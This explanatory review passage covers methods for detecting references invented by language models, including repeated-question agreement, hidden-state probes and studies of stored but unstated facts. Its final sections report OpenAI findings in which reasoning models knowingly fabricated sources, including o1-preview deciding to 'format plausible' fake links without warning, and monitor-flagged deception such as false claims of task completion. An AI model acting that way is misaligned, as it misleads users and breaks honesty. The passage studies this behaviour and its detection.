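A title can suggest a famous author so strongly that the model guesses the same name every time. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three conversations attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the well-known "Introduction to Operations Research". For another invented title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic "Exploratory Data Analysis". Both invented titles resemble real ones, so this test has the same weakness as probes do with blended references.

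Direct questions can also fail. Agrawal and colleagues found that models sometimes confirmed that invented surveys and book chapters existed because their titles sounded plausible.

The opposite error affects real but obscure works. A model may have stored a title without its authors, so it will guess the names, and the guesses will vary. The researchers printed the indirect scores for 30 titles from each of two models, all of which Bing treated as real. Eight of ChatGPT's 30 scored exactly 0, including the real "Handbook of Imaging Materials". GPT-4 did better, with 19 titles scoring 1 and only two scoring 0. Of 30 titles that GPT-4 had invented, 26 scored 0.

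The test also covers only the title, so a reference with the right title but the wrong page numbers would pass. Agrawal and colleagues suggest asking about the year and venue as well. They point out that these answers are harder to score, because the same paper often appears in different years as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article.

Fabricated references could become harder to detect once they get into print. *Hallucination Detector* cites an audit in which the share of biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. If later models train on these papers, they may memorize an invented title together with its invented authors. They would then name the same authors every time, and the reference would look real. This is only a prediction so far, and models are unlikely to retain much about a reference that appears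 in a single paper.

### Newer tests and their cost

Naser tested a simpler kind of agreement on ten newer models. He gave each model the same request for papers three times and checked which titles it repeated, rather than asking it about a finished reference. Of the titles that a model gave in two or three runs, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave in only one.

Agreement between different models was an even better sign that a work existed. Only 16.5% of titles produced by a single model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those produced by exactly two models and 95.6% of those produced by three or more. But related models' answers are not independent. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs shared 15% to 25%.

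Naser's explanation for these results is that models recall real citations reliably and invent false ones at random. This is too simple, because in the experiments on software packages, models often repeated the same invented name, and models from different companies sometimes produced the same one. Titles are longer than package names, so exact repeats are less likely, but a short generic title could easily recur.

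Filtering by agreement also removes real references. More than a quarter of the titles that appeared in only one run were real, and these are probably the lesser-known works that a researcher would most want help finding. Naser doesn't report what share of all real references the filter would remove.

The table compares the methods. The scores come from different models and different labels, so small differences between them mean little.

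| Method | Extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest direct question (GPT-4) | About 290 tokens per title | AUROC 0.887 |
| Indirect question (GPT-4) | About 580 tokens per title | AUROC 0.878 |
| Same request three times (ten models) | Three times the original cost | 88.9% of recurring titles are real |
| Same request to several models | At least three times the original cost | 95.6% of titles from three or more models are real |
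| Classifier that reads only the citation | Under a millisecond | AUROC 0.876 |

Naser's text classifier scored about as well as questioning GPT-4, at almost no cost. A good score from questioning is therefore weaker evidence of stored knowledge, since a classifier can score nearly as well using only the surface features of a citation.

Looking a reference up is better than any of these methods when a database is available. Running all the questions on GPT-4 cost Agrawal and colleagues about 7.4 cents per title, while the Bing search that supplied the correct labels cost 2.5 cents. They call their method "impractically expensive" and value it mainly as evidence about what models store. *Decoding Memories* (2025) speeds up agreement checks by up to three times by removing repeated computation, but they are still slower than a single answer.

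Disagreement between answers still works as a warning sign in recent models. Kalai and colleagues had models decline any question on which two answers disagreed, which removed many errors but also some correct answers. However, Obeso and colleagues found that probes detected invented details in long answers better than repeated attempts or token probability did.

Asking a model how confident it is seems to work less well. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were "confident exist", yet more than half of the citations they recalled failed the check. The prompt also required at least eight papers, so a model with only five in memory couldn't follow both instructions. The two GPT-5 models gave about half as many citations as most of the others and had the lowest error rates, which suggests that they gave more weight to the instruction about confidence. Naser didn't test a prompt without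 that instruction, so its effect is unknown.

### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

A model that gives the wrong author for a real book may still have stored the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Inside-Out*, using about 1,700 questions about who wrote a book, who married whom, who made a product and which label released a record. The question about books is the same as an indirect question about a reference.

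They generated 1,000 answers to each question with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They then measured knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

The result depends on where the scores come from. The researchers compared the probability that the model writes an answer, the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and a probe on its hidden states. They also tried asking the model to state its confidence as a number, but dropped this because it performed poorly.

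One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW", because BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put three of the eight pairs in the right order (K = 0.375). The "True" method ranked five correctly (0.625), and the probe ranked all eight correctly (1).

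Averaged over all models and question types, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best other method. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts.

Some of these cases may be luck. With only four distinct wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put a single correct answer first one time in five. But luck can't easily explain the average gap, which appeared for all three models and all four kinds of question.

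Repeating a question rarely brings out such facts. The most common of the 1,000 answers was right 22.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% for a single answer made from the most probable tokens. Letting the probe choose the answer raised this to 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Unstable answers about an author are therefore weak evidence that a model has stored nothing about the book.

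Much larger models also fail to state facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two in each direction. One question might ask where the band Oasis played its first concert, and the reverse question which band played its first concert at that club.

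GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed. It could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most viewed.

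Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the models only had to pick the right answer from a list, reverse questions were no harder. This could matter for references because most bibliographies put the authors before the title, so asking who wrote a work reverses the order in which a model has usually seen the two. Naming the authors and asking whether they wrote the work might therefore reveal knowledge that an open question misses, though the model might also say "yes" too readily.

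These percentages probably don't apply to references in general. Wikipedia is a prominent source that developers are likely to favour in training, and Calderon and colleagues warn that other material may give different results. A model that has stored nearly every fact in their test may never have learned the page numbers of a little-cited article.

Step-by-step reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered far fewer of the facts they hadn't stored, so it seems to help mainly with retrieval. The same effect could explain part of GPT-5.5's improvement on references at high reasoning effort. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that, by default, reasoning models don't retrieve facts as well as they could, and that further training can improve their retrieval.

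Reasoning can also introduce new errors. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) confirm that reasoning helps models reach answers they otherwise couldn't. But they also find that when a model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. A model that first names a false co-author could then produce a false title as a result.

### Inventions acknowledged in written reasoning

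A model's written reasoning occasionally shows that it is inventing a source, along with some sign that it can't provide a real one. OpenAI (2024) looked for such cases before releasing o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It had GPT-4o check the reasoning and answers in 102,443 responses to artificial prompts for deception. GPT-4o flagged 811 responses, or 0.8%.

OpenAI classed 389 of these responses (0.38%) as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the reasoning contained some evidence of awareness that the answer was incorrect. They occurred mainly when a user asked for articles, websites or books and the model could not search for them. Another 183 responses (0.18%) contained false information with no such evidence in the reasoning.

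In one case, a user asked for more references about brownies. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses, and "so should format plausible ones". It then listed a dozen recipes with links and descriptions, but gave no warning. According to OpenAI, the links were fake.

How much the model "knew" is disputed. In *why is o1 so deceptive*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one commenter notes that the first link belongs to a real baking website with many brownie recipes, and that GPT-4o took the link to be genuine. The model may therefore have produced an address that it would also have judged likely to work. Another argument is that the user obviously wanted real references, and that the model would have said so if asked. The model's reasoning included the fact that it couldn't check its links, which its answer left out. The reasoning doesn't show that the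 model had identified any particular link as false.

Three months later, OpenAI (2024) repeated the test on the finished o1 and found 43 intentional hallucinations (0.04%), again mostly in response to requests for sources. The decline is large, but OpenAI had also changed the categories and no longer listed unintentional hallucinations separately.

The example in the second report is less convincing. A user asked for papers on X-ray detectors and related topics, and o1 supplied an article by Souza and Santos in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*. OpenAI couldn't find the article in a quick search, and writes that o1's reasoning suggests the model knew it could not find references. But the part of the reasoning that OpenAI printed contains only a statement that references will follow.

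The true rates could be quite different. GPT-4o was 92% accurate on a small set of test cases, but that figure doesn't measure how many real cases it missed among 100,000 mostly honest responses. GPT-4o could also find only acknowledgements that the model had written down. If a response contains none, the model may have had no sign of the error, or it may have left that sign out of its reasoning. This kind of evidence doesn't exist for models that write no reasoning, including most of those in the studies of fabricated references. A probe that detects a fabricated citation in their hidden states doesn't replace a written admission.

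OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a later test on conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. These rates are higher than o1's, but they come from different conversations and cover every kind of deception, such as false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI gives no separate figure for invented references.

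To reduce deception, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some of these tasks gave the model a web browser that didn't work. In one such test, o3 answered deceptively 61% of the time and GPT-5 11%. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, not citing sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI notes that many of those cases had no relevant sources to cite.
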